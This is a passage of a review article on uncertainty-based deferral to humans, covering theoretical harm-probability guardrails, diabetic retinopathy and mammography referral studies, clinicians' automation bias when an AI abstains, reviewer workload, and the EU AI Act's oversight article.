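*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes an agent that needs no posterior. The agent asks a mentor for help when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. The paper proves that both the number of questions and the total shortfall from the mentor's performance grow more slowly than time, even when some errors are irreversible. The agent must be able to transfer what it learns between similar situations, and it learns slowly when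 situations differ in many ways. If situations vary along ten dimensions, a tenfold increase in time raises the bound on the shortfall about ninefold.

### Bounds on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues apply similar mathematics to a *guardrail*, a check that blocks an action if its probability of harm is too high. If the data are independent draws from one unchanging process, the guardrail uses the probability of harm predicted by the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. In the opening example, the products are $0.95 \times 0.2\% = 0.19\%$ and $0.05 \times 12.2\% = 0.61\%$, so the guardrail would use 12.2%. With enough data, an estimate chosen this way is never below the true probability, but the theorem does not specify how much data is needed.

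For data that depend on earlier events, they rank the theories by posterior weight. They keep each theory that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. Call this set $I^\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time step,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \ \le\ \max_{i \in I^{\alpha}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

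$\alpha$ must be below 0.0005 for 95% confidence if the prior weight on the truth is 1%. The pessimistic models in the opening example would easily stay in the set.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling problem with ten options, in which any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare and reward was low. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked too little and explosions were frequent. With intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail based on the ordinary posterior average, which allowed no explosions when its cut-off was low. This similarity is perhaps unsurprising, because the simulation drew the truth from the agent's own prior, and the posterior average is hard to beat when the prior is right.

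A risk threshold that seems cautious for one decision may be too high for a series of decisions. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions with a threshold of 10%. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%.

### When the truth is not among the models

The guarantees of Cohen and Hutter and of Bengio and colleagues apply only if the true model has some prior weight. The appendix to Bengio and colleagues' paper gives an example of what can happen when it has none. In the example, an action is harmful half the time, but the system considers only two theories, which put the chance of harm at 10% and 90%. The theories start with equal weight. Each harmless outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the 10% theory by 9, and each harmful outcome divides them by 9.

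Once harmless outcomes lead by three, the odds are 729 to 1 in favor of the 10% theory. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the 90% theory then drops out of the set, and the upper bound on the probability of harm becomes 10%, although the true probability is 50%. The chance of a lead of at least three is 38% after 100 outcomes and 49% after 10,000, so more data make the failure more likely. Lowering $\alpha$ to one in a million barely helps. The lead then has to reach seven, but the chance of that after 10,000 outcomes is still 47%.

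*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) suggests treating a belief that has not settled on one hypothesis as evidence of misspecification. An ordinary Bayesian posterior would often pass that test here, because it is usually almost certain of one hypothesis or the other. A simple calibration check would expose the problem quickly, since half the outcomes are harmful when the system predicts a 10% chance of harm.

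A worst-case rule would also fail with the earlier model that wrongly doubled the risk for a second symptom, because that model's whole 95% interval for patients with one symptom was below their true risk.

Cohen and Hutter include every computable model of the world, which makes it almost harmless to assume that the set contains the true model but makes the posterior impossible to compute. A set small enough to compute with will probably leave out the true model. Conformal methods avoid this problem by comparing predictions with real outcomes, but they do so only for cases like those already seen.

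### Assumptions and workload

| Rule | What it assumes | Cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over plausible models | The set includes a model close to the truth | Many when data are scarce: the first 230 well patients in the example, compared with 99 for the average |
| Conformal, a threshold per class | New cases of each class resemble past ones, and there are enough of them | 38% in Singh and colleagues' test, at a 10% error rate |
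| Agent with a mentor | The true world and the mentor are among the models | Many at first, then fewer: 4% of requests in the travel agency |

These workloads come from very different problems, so they can't be used to rank the rules. For a hospital with a few hundred labelled patients of its own, conformal thresholds are the most practical choice, because staff can check the coverage against outcomes and recalibrate when it falls. A bound from separately trained networks is a useful addition for unfamiliar scans, which conformal thresholds do not cover. The mentor results are further from practical use. They show that an agent can learn to ask for help less often without first making every mistake itself, but they measure success against the mentor's own performance, so an agent that missed as many tumours as its mentor would count as successful.

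## Tests of uncertainty-based referral in medicine

Medical researchers have mostly tested a simpler rule than these. They rank cases by uncertainty, refer the most uncertain share to a doctor (medical papers call this *referral*), and score the system on the rest. Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification*, credit the method to a 2017 study by Christian Leibig and colleagues. That study concerned diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can lead to blindness and that doctors look for in photographs of the back of the eye. Leibig's team found that a network with Monte Carlo dropout gave more robust results than an ordinary one. The spread of the sampled outputs and the entropy of their average worked about equally well as measures of uncertainty.

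Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) created a public benchmark for uncertainty-based referral in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*. Their comparison of dropout with an ordinary network is unusually well controlled because both used the same trained weights. The dropout predictions were averaged over 100 runs. On American photographs, deferring the most uncertain half raised accuracy on the rest from 84.2% to 86.1% for the ordinary network and from 84.5% to 91.3% for dropout. On photographs from India, deferring half raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.5% for the ordinary network and from 78.6% to 84.1% for dropout.

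With two classes, the entropy of the predictive probability depends only on how close that probability is to 50%. Dropout therefore improved the results by averaging predictions, which changed the order of the images, rather than by providing a separate measure of ignorance.

### The RETINA benchmark

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) extended this work into a larger benchmark called RETINA. Its networks have about ten times as many parameters as the earlier ones. The task is to detect sight-threatening disease, defined as a grade of moderate or worse on a five-step scale.

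In the main test, Band and colleagues train the networks on 35,126 American images, then test them on 42,670 other American images and 2,929 from India. The Indian images are noisier and come from a different population and different equipment. About 19% of the American test images show sight-threatening disease, so a network that always answered "no" would be right on about 81% of them.

They compared twelve methods and trained each one six times. The Bayesian networks average five sampled predictions, and each ensemble combines three networks. All of them defer the images with the highest predictive entropy. The table gives accuracy on the images each system kept, for half of the methods:

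| Method | US, none deferred | US, 50% deferred | US, 70% deferred | India, none deferred | India, 50% deferred | India, 70% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Mean-field variational | 85.7% | 94.5% | 95.9% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
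| Ensemble of dropout networks | 91.6% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 87.8% | 95.4% | 96.7% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% |

On American images, deferring the most uncertain half caught between 81% and 87% of the errors with all six methods, compared with an expected 50% for a half chosen at random. The ordinary network's confidence was already a good guide to its errors, much better than in the 2019 benchmark.

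On Indian images, the same calculation gives 76% for the ensemble of mean-field networks, 70% for the deep ensemble, 55% for the ordinary network and 52% for the ensemble of dropout networks. The last method is barely better than chance, but a developer with only American data would have chosen it because it was the best method on American images.

The developer could not have foreseen this from calibration error either. On Indian images, the single mean-field network had a higher ECE than the single dropout network (0.13 versus 0.09), but deferring half of the images caught 75% of the mean-field network's errors and only 55% of the dropout network's.

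### Where deferral made results worse

Band and colleagues put more weight on another measure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the share of pairs of one diseased and one healthy eye in which the model assigns the diseased eye the higher risk. Before deferral, the ordinary network's AUC was 92.2% on Indian images and 87.4% on American ones. On the Indian images, it fell to 80.1% after 50% were deferred and to 55.4% after 70%. The AUC of most other methods fell too.

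The AUC of the kept images can fall sharply while accuracy barely changes. Suppose a system keeps images of 85 healthy eyes and 15 diseased ones and confidently calls all 100 healthy. Its accuracy is 85%, but its AUC may be close to 50%. The ordinary network probably did something similar, giving nearly all of the kept images the same label and making its errors on the rarer class. If that class was disease, these errors were the missed cases that deferral is supposed to prevent.

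Britain's National Health Service recommends that systems screening for eye disease detect at least 85% of diseased eyes and correctly clear at least 80% of healthy ones. Nearly every method met this standard on Indian images, but only the dropout methods met it on American images.

The problem could be worse in a real clinic, which would more likely set a fixed threshold on uncertainty than defer a fixed share of each data set, as RETINA does. When Band and colleagues compared Indian images with American ones, the Indian image had the higher uncertainty in only 38% of pairs, for both the ordinary network and dropout. A threshold set in America would therefore tend to defer a smaller share of Indian images than of American ones.

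Some local data may help. Band and colleagues also chose the networks' settings using 733 other Indian images, without training on them. Averaged over all deferral rates, accuracy on the Indian test images rose from 88.9% to 90.8% for dropout and from 87.3% to 88.2% for the ordinary network, but fell from 91.0% to 90.7% for the deep ensemble.

### Disease more severe than any in training

RETINA's other test excludes the two most severe grades from training. The networks train on 33,545 American images with at most moderate disease, then classify 3,524 images of severe or more advanced disease. These all show sight-threatening disease, so any error is a false negative.

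| Method | None deferred | 50% deferred | 70% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 74.4% | 93.2% | 98.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Mean-field variational | 71.5% | 86.7% | 94.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 89.8% | 97.0% |

Deferral helped all four methods, and dropout did best. With half of the images deferred, dropout missed disease in about 9 of the 1,762 images it kept, while the ordinary network missed about 120. Mean-field inference, which had performed best on the Indian images, did worse than the ordinary network here. Band and colleagues found that both gave low uncertainty to many severe cases that they classified as harmless.

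### Finnish hospital data

Jaskari and colleagues repeated the main test with other networks and added images from routine work at a Finnish hospital. For networks trained on American images, deferral raised the AUC on American, French and Finnish images but lowered it on Indian images for all ten methods. Mean-field inference lost its advantage. Deferring half the images lowered its AUC from 95.6% to 85.2%, compared with a drop from 95.5% to 88.8% for the ordinary network. The evidence that deferral fails on Indian images is therefore stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the methods on those images.

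When networks trained on the Finnish images were tested on American ones, deferring half of the images lowered the ordinary network's AUC from 88.3% to 86.5% but raised the dropout network's from 88.2% to 90.4%.

Jaskari and colleagues also tested predictions of the exact grade on the five-step scale. They used a score that penalizes each error by the square of the distance between the two grades, so confusing grades 0 and 4 is penalized sixteen times as much as confusing 0 and 1. Deferral by entropy improved this score on the public data sets but not on the Finnish one. A new measure based on the expected penalty worked better on the Finnish data. The expected-cost rule would predict this, since entropy does not depend on how far apart the grades are.

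### The cases that drop out of the score

All of these tests leave the deferred images out of the score, but patients would benefit only if doctors did well enough on those images.

In RETINA, deferring half of the American images to doctors would improve accuracy only if the doctors were right on more than 85.4% of them. The ensemble of dropout networks was right on 91.6% of all the images and 97.8% of the half it kept, so it was right on 85.4% of the half it deferred. Doctors who were right on 90% of the deferred images would raise overall accuracy modestly, to 93.9%, while doctors who were right on 80% would lower it to 88.9%. Doctors may not reach the required accuracy, since blurred or borderline photographs are probably hard for them too.

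The benchmark cannot measure the doctor's error rate, because the "true" grade of each image is itself an expert's reading, and Band and colleagues acknowledge that some grades are wrong. It also doesn't measure how people respond when a system declines to answer, because no human readers take part in the test.

### Deferring parts of an image

Two studies from 2026 apply deferral to outputs more complex than a yes-or-no label. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) used a network that marks which pixels of a retina photograph belong to blood vessels, and deferred individual pixels.

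Maganti compared dropout, averaged over 30 runs, with *test-time augmentation*, which runs the same network on six flipped and rotated copies of the image and measures how much the predictions differ. Augmentation uses a single set of weights, so it is not Bayesian, but it was better at finding errors. Given a wrong pixel and a right one, it assigned higher uncertainty to the wrong one in 88% of pairs, compared with 72% for dropout and 83% for an ensemble of five networks. It also took about a third as long as dropout.

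| Uncertainty from | Deferral rule | Pixels deferred | Error rate before | Error rate on kept pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | One threshold for all images | 33% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Dropout | Fixed share of each image | 25% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Dropout | Uncertain and close to 50% | 11% | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| Augmentation | One threshold for all images | 13% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| Augmentation | Fixed share of each image | 25% | 6.4% | 1.3% |
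| Augmentation | Uncertain and close to 50% | 12% | 6.4% | 2.9% |

Maganti concludes that the deferral rule matters as much as the uncertainty estimate. This seems right for dropout, since the third rule left fewer errors than the first while deferring a third as many pixels. The evidence is weaker for augmentation, because its best result came from deferring about twice as many pixels, and the other two rules performed almost identically at similar deferral rates. Temperature scaling didn't improve deferral with either method, which is consistent with the earlier finding that rescaling rarely changes the order of cases.

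The test set had only 20 images. It is also unclear how anyone would use the output, since a quarter of a 512 × 512 image is about 65,000 pixels, and Maganti admits that scattered pixels may be impractical to review.

### Deferring prescriptions for epilepsy

In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a system for children's epilepsy clinics in Uganda, where specialists are scarce. A language model reads a patient's clinic notes and proposes three drug regimens. During a learning phase with 50 patients, it compares its proposals with what the doctor prescribed and writes recurring lessons into its own prompt. This produces 15 prompts, one from each round.

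Rajesh and colleagues treat each version of the prompt as a separate model. They weight the versions by how well their proposals matched the prescriptions of 20 further patients, keep the best five, and average their answers. A version's first proposal counts as 85% likely, its second as 11% and its third as 4%. If four of five equally weighted versions put a regimen first and the other puts it second, the confidence in that regimen is

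$$0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.11 = 70\%$$

The system defers visits where the highest confidence is low. They tested it on two groups of patients from different hospitals:

| Visits the system keeps | Agreement with the doctor, first group | Agreement with the doctor, second group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

The system's confidence was also roughly calibrated at the high end. When it was at least 90%, the system agreed with the doctor on 94% and 96% of visits.

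The method is Bayesian in form, but it averages over a short list of prompts and leaves the language model's weights fixed. The Bayesian weighting contributed little, since weighting the versions by simple accuracy gave almost the same results. The benefit seems to come from having several versions that can disagree.

A Ugandan prescription may reflect what the pharmacy had in stock, as Rajesh and colleagues point out, so agreement with the doctor does not show that the drug was the best choice. The researchers chose the deferral levels after the fact and state that the system is not validated for prescribing on its own.

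### Mammograms with recorded readings

Breast screening allows a better test because screening programmes keep records of radiologists' decisions. In many programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and women with suspicious findings are recalled for further tests. Later records reveal *interval cancers*, which appear between screenings. Researchers can therefore simulate deferral by using the radiologists' actual reading for every case that the AI would have handed over.

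*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch team's study of uncertainty-based referral. The data covered 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. The team used data from half of the women to set thresholds and data from the other half to test them. If the AI was certain, it alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, the two radiologists' original decision stood.

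The AI decided 38% of the examinations by itself. Per 1,000 examinations, the hybrid strategy found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.6 women, while the two radiologists found 6.7 and recalled 23.9. The AI's AUC was 0.96 for certain predictions and 0.87 for uncertain ones, which supports the premise that errors are concentrated in the uncertain cases.

The test half had about 20,700 examinations, so a difference of 0.1 per 1,000 is only about two cancers. Where the AI's predictions were certain, the AI detected 85.4% of the cancers and the radiologists detected 88.9%. The AI's predictions were uncertain more often for younger women with dense breasts.

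Whether this uncertainty was Bayesian depends partly on the definition. HealthDay reports that the team tried eight measures, and the best was the entropy of the average probability of cancer in the most suspicious region. In a smaller, earlier study of 367 mammograms with cancer and a comparison group, Verboom, Kroes and colleagues sampled outputs using "stochastic layer depth", which skips layers of the network at random. If the later system produced its average in the same way, it resembled Monte Carlo dropout, which is at best a loose approximation to a posterior.

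CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, is a learning-to-defer method for existing AI systems. It uses past cases that have the AI's score, a clinician's decision and a confirmed diagnosis to look for the ranges of scores in which the clinician does better than the AI. It then defers new cases in those ranges to a clinician. It doesn't need a Bayesian model, but it depends on future clinicians and patients resembling the recorded ones.

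Simulations can also show how many cancers would be missed if an AI system cleared too many examinations. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* uses 122,969 Norwegian examinations that an AI system scored from 1 to 10 for suspicion of cancer. Clearing examinations scored 1 to 5 without a human reading would have halved the reading volume and reduced cancers found from 6.1 to 6.0 per 1,000. Clearing those scored 1 to 9 would have reduced cancers found to 5.3 per 1,000, a loss of roughly 100 cancers. This rule is based on suspicion rather than uncertainty, although examinations with the lowest suspicion scores mostly have low uncertainty too.

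### The German PRAIM study

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied an AI system in actual use among 461,818 women aged 50 to 69. The study, PRAIM, ran at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The system grew out of a "decision referral" design that Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) had tested on past mammograms in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. In that design, the algorithm classifies the mammograms for which its certainty is high and refers the rest to radiologists.

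In PRAIM, radiologists still read every mammogram. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. For the most suspicious ones, it showed a "safety net" alert if a radiologist was about to clear the woman. The study therefore tested sorting and alerts, not automatic decisions. Eisemann and colleagues write that the tags mark the examinations the AI rated least and most suspicious. Such tagging requires only a score with two thresholds, not a Bayesian model.

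Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. At least one of the two readers did so for 260,739 women, and the other 201,079 served as the control group. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The AI group had 37.4 recalls per 1,000 women and the control group had 38.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

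The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. In the AI group, radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations tagged as normal, which a policy of automatically clearing those examinations would have missed. Eisemann and colleagues simulated that policy and still found 16.7% more cancers than in the control group, with 15.0% fewer recalls. In the study itself, the system did not reduce the number of readings, but it saved time because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others.

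More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never cause harm. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance. A higher detection rate may therefore overstate the benefit to women.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

A 2026 study went further and left low-risk mammograms unread by radiologists. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. The programme found 15% more cancers, but recalls also rose by nearly 15%. The Dutch simulation had predicted no change in cancer detection or recalls, though it used a different system and rule.

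| Study | Examinations no radiologist reads | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | Recalls per 1,000, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch hybrid, simulated | 38% | 6.6 and 6.7 | 23.6 and 23.9 |
| Norwegian scores 1 to 5 cleared, simulated | About 50% | 6.0 and 6.1 | 26 and 32 |
| PRAIM, as run | None | 6.7 and 5.7 | 37.4 and 38.3 |
| PRAIM, automatic clearing simulated | 57% | About 6.7 and 5.7 | About 33 and 38 |
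| 2026 study, as run | About two-thirds | 15% higher with AI | Nearly 15% higher with AI |

Installing a system at new sites can also reveal problems that tests on past data missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past examinations from five British screening services. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader 43.7%, counting those that appeared during 39 months of follow-up. When the researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough that they had to reset its thresholds. A deferral system with the old thresholds would have decided a different share of cases than it had in testing.

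### Simulation, observation and randomised trials

Retrospective simulation is inexpensive and lets researchers compare many thresholds on the same women. Its main weakness is missing follow-up. When the AI would have recalled a woman but the radiologists did not, she had no further tests at the time, so some cancers that the AI detected may look like false alarms. Interval cancers reveal only some of these cases. The recorded readings also come from radiologists who saw the normal mix of cases, whereas under deferral they would see only the uncertain ones.

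Prospective observational studies include real working conditions, but their groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the AI. In PRAIM, before adjustment, the AI group had only 8% more cancers found than the control group and 16% more recalls. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists read each examination and for the AI's own prediction, partly because radiologists tended to use the AI viewer for examinations already tagged as normal. The adjustment raised the cancer difference to 17.6% and turned the increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The adjustment seems reasonable, and a check with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no effect. But the result depends on having measured everything that influenced the radiologists' choice to use the AI viewer.

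A randomised trial removes that dependence because chance decides which women's mammograms go through the AI. Eisemann and colleagues list one such trial, MASAI, among the earlier prospective studies that found more cancers with AI support but had conflicting results on recalls.

A trial of deferral itself would have to be very large. If ordinary reading finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a trial would need about 260,000 women in each group to show that deferral finds at most 10% fewer, with the usual 80% power and a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. Accepting a possible loss of 20% would reduce this to about 65,000 per group. The researchers would then have to wait for interval cancers to appear, because they couldn't tell on the day of screening which women the AI had wrongly cleared.

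## What human reviewers do with deferred cases

The fourth premise of the case for deferral is that the reviewer does better than the system on deferred cases. The mammography simulations cannot fully test this, because their recorded readings do not show what doctors do after a system declines to answer.

### Average accuracy and hard cases

Suppose a classifier and a doctor each read the same 1,000 scans. The classifier is unsure about 300 of them, and the doctor finds those 300 harder too:

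| | 700 scans the classifier is sure about | 300 scans it is unsure about | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 97% right | 82% right | 92.5% right |
| Doctor | 98% right | 80% right | 92.6% right |

The doctor gets 80% of the 300 deferred scans right, which brings the accuracy of the whole system to 91.9%, lower than it would be without any reviews. A hospital that knew only the doctor's overall accuracy would expect the doctor to get 92.6% of the deferred scans right and the system's accuracy to rise to 95.7%.

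The result depends on why the scans are hard. A doctor who can look up the patient's history or an earlier scan might get 90% of the 300 right, and deferral would then raise overall accuracy to 94.9%. A hospital can test this by giving its doctors past deferred cases with known outcomes, mixed in with ordinary ones. This measures how well they judge hard cases, but they might behave differently if they knew the system had deferred.

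### An experiment on abstention

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Most were physicians, and about a quarter were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each clinician read nine written cases based on real patients admitted to hospital with acute respiratory failure. These patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. Each disease has its own standard treatment, so every case required three separate decisions.

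The clinicians reviewed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, they were randomly assigned to one of two groups. In one group, 125 clinicians saw the AI's predictions for all three diseases. In the other, 134 clinicians saw the same predictions, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced any prediction likely to mislead them. Three of the six cases had at least one such prediction.

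The researchers decided which predictions to withhold by comparing them with the known diagnoses, and only about a tenth of the withheld predictions were correct. A calibrated system that chooses the likelier of two answers is right at least half the time, even on the cases it is least sure about, so no real uncertainty estimate could pick out errors this well. The experiment therefore tests how people react to abstention, but not whether a system abstains on the right cases.

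These are the results for the decisions on which the AI was mostly wrong:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without the disease | Left untreated with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| All predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Misleading predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong advice made clinicians significantly worse on all three measures. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Withholding the advice brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still left 42% of the diseases untreated, a statistically significant increase from 31% when they worked without AI. Accuracy also remained lower, at 55% compared with 62%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

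Abstention recovered 5 of the 12 points of accuracy lost to wrong advice. Its benefit is much smaller if a missed illness costs 1,000 and an unnecessary treatment costs 100, as in the earlier examples. For 100 patients with a disease and 100 without it, clinicians' mistakes at the error rates in the table would cost 35,000 without AI, 46,500 with all predictions shown and 46,100 with the misleading ones withheld. Abstention would remove only 400 of the 11,500 that the wrong advice added.

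These figures are fairly uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 62% runs from 47% to 75%. The researchers compared each AI group only with the cases done without AI, so they give no significance test for the improvement from 50% to 55%. They also fitted a separate statistical model to each column, which is why the 55% is slightly lower than the two error rates beside it would allow. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference between those cases and the later ones, but not a difference between the two AI groups.

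### Why clinicians missed more disease

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that clinicians may have taken "the model defers to you" as a hint that the disease was absent. Before starting, everyone in that group had to confirm that the message meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but answering correctly does not prove that they still had this in mind twenty minutes later. The second is *availability bias*, the tendency to judge something more likely if it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may settle on heart failure and stop looking.

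The second explanation would apply only when a system answers some questions about a patient and abstains on others. It fits an earlier wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues. Participants in that experiment saw either everything the AI had predicted or nothing, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. A system that gives one yes-or-no answer per scan may therefore avoid part of the problem.

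Experience with such tools may also matter. Among clinicians who had never used one in their practice, the share of diseases left untreated rose from 30% without AI to 43% with abstention. Among those who had, it rose only from 35% to 37%. This suggests that training could help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to separate these factors.

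If clinicians did take the message as a sign of health, their conclusion was the opposite of what a real deferral would usually justify. In the earlier example, 2% of the clinic's patients were ill. The system cleared everyone with a risk below 1%, and 8.2% of the patients it deferred were ill. A doctor who knows only that the system deferred a patient should therefore consider illness about four times as likely as before. A message that included the illness rate among deferred patients might work better than one that only reported the deferral, though the experiment did not test this.

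### Showing uncertainty instead of hiding advice

Another option is to show doubtful predictions with some indication of how far to trust them. The abstention experiment did not test this properly, even in the group that saw every prediction, because the scores shown were not calibrated probabilities. For each disease, the researchers set 50 on the 0 to 100 scale as the point where the model would flag as many patients as actually had the disease. About 8% of patients had COPD, so a COPD score of 50 put a patient at the edge of the top 8% of scores, and the patient's risk could have been far from 50%.

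In a controlled study of 272 participants, Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Confidence Scores*) compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Stating its overall accuracy, which they call the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Telling participants how the AI had performed on similar past cases improved them, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. The participants did not report understanding the system any better, so asking users whether they understand a tool may be a poor way to judge whether they use it well.

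It makes sense that local figures would help, because an AI that is right 90% of the time overall may have been right on only 11 of the 20 past cases most like the current one. With so few cases, the true accuracy on cases of this kind could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%, but even 77% is well below 90%.

The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar. The network discussed earlier had learned to treat a chest drain as the sign of a collapsed lung. For a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain, the useful comparison is with other patients whose collapsed lungs were untreated, on whom the network often failed. If the system measures similarity by the network's own internal features, it may instead pick healthy patients without drains, on whom the network was nearly always right. The doctor would then see a high accuracy rate for supposedly similar cases, even though the prediction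 for this patient was wrong.

Prediction sets can also show uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which people did a difficult task with no help, with a fixed number of the most likely labels, or with a conformal set, which is longer when the classifier is less certain. The researchers matched the two kinds of set on how often they contained the right answer. People made better decisions with the conformal sets, probably because the length of each set showed how uncertain the classifier was about that case.

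This benefit requires a task with many possible labels. If a patient is either ill or well, the only non-empty sets are {ill}, {well} and {ill, well}, and the last gives the doctor no more information than an abstention.

Sets also leave out how likely each diagnosis is, which doctors need to know. A set that contains "benign" and "cancer" is compatible with a 3% risk of cancer and with a 60% risk, which call for different actions. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that the best way to use a set is not well defined, whereas a calibrated probability can go straight into an expected-loss calculation. The paper also finds no clear account of how sets affect people's decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty. For a decision between two actions, showing a calibrated probability with the record on similar cases seems most promising, but these experiments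 did not test that combination.

### When reviewers run out of time

All of this assumes the reviewer has time to look. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 scans a day and its system defers 200 of them to one doctor, who can read 240 in an eight-hour day at two minutes each. Then the clinic installs a new scanner. Its images differ from those the classifier was trained on, so the classifier's uncertainty rises and the system defers 400 scans a day, 160 more than the doctor can read.

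| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the threshold and let the queue grow | After ten working days, 1,600 scans are waiting, and a new one will wait almost seven working days |
| Loosen the threshold until only 240 scans are deferred | The system decides 160 more cases a day by itself |
| Read all 400 on the same day | The doctor has 72 seconds for each scan instead of two minutes |

Letting the queue grow is only a stopgap, because the wait lengthens every day until the clinic finds another doctor or adapts the classifier to the new scanner. The wait is also dangerous for any patients who need urgent treatment. The clinic can reduce that danger by having the doctor read the highest-risk scans first, but the doctor may then never get to the lowest-risk ones.

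The clinic can estimate the cost of loosening the threshold. If the system clears the 160 deferred patients with the lowest estimated risks, and 3% of them are ill, it sends home about five ill patients a day. At the usual cost of 1,000 per missed illness, that costs 4,800 a day, while a perfect reviewer would cost 1,600 at the usual fee of 10 per patient. It would be worth paying a second doctor up to three times the usual fee to read these cases.

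If the 3% comes from the classifier, it is also likely to be an underestimate, because classifiers are often overconfident after a shift. The clinic would be relying more on the classifier's probabilities just when they had become less reliable.

Some systems avoid queues by always deferring a fixed number of cases, such as the 240 most uncertain each day. When more cases are uncertain, the risk threshold for deferral rises automatically, and staff may not notice. Clinics using this rule should record the threshold each day and investigate when it rises. Workload can also stay stable when the cases change. A shift like the one from American to Indian eye photographs, which tended to lower the networks' uncertainty, could even shorten the queue.

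Published figures on reviewers' workload are scarce. One set comes from Utah, where an AI from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests. According to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests in its first months and referred 28% to physicians, for reasons such as a missing laboratory test or a new symptom. Physicians considered 69% of the referrals appropriate. The others, about 9% of all requests, may have taken physicians' time unnecessarily.

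Physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal decisions at first, and with 97% after a second physician reviewed them. The increase suggests that some of the apparent errors were the first physician's. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, although the state has begun an independent review.

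### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers (the companies that develop AI systems) to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

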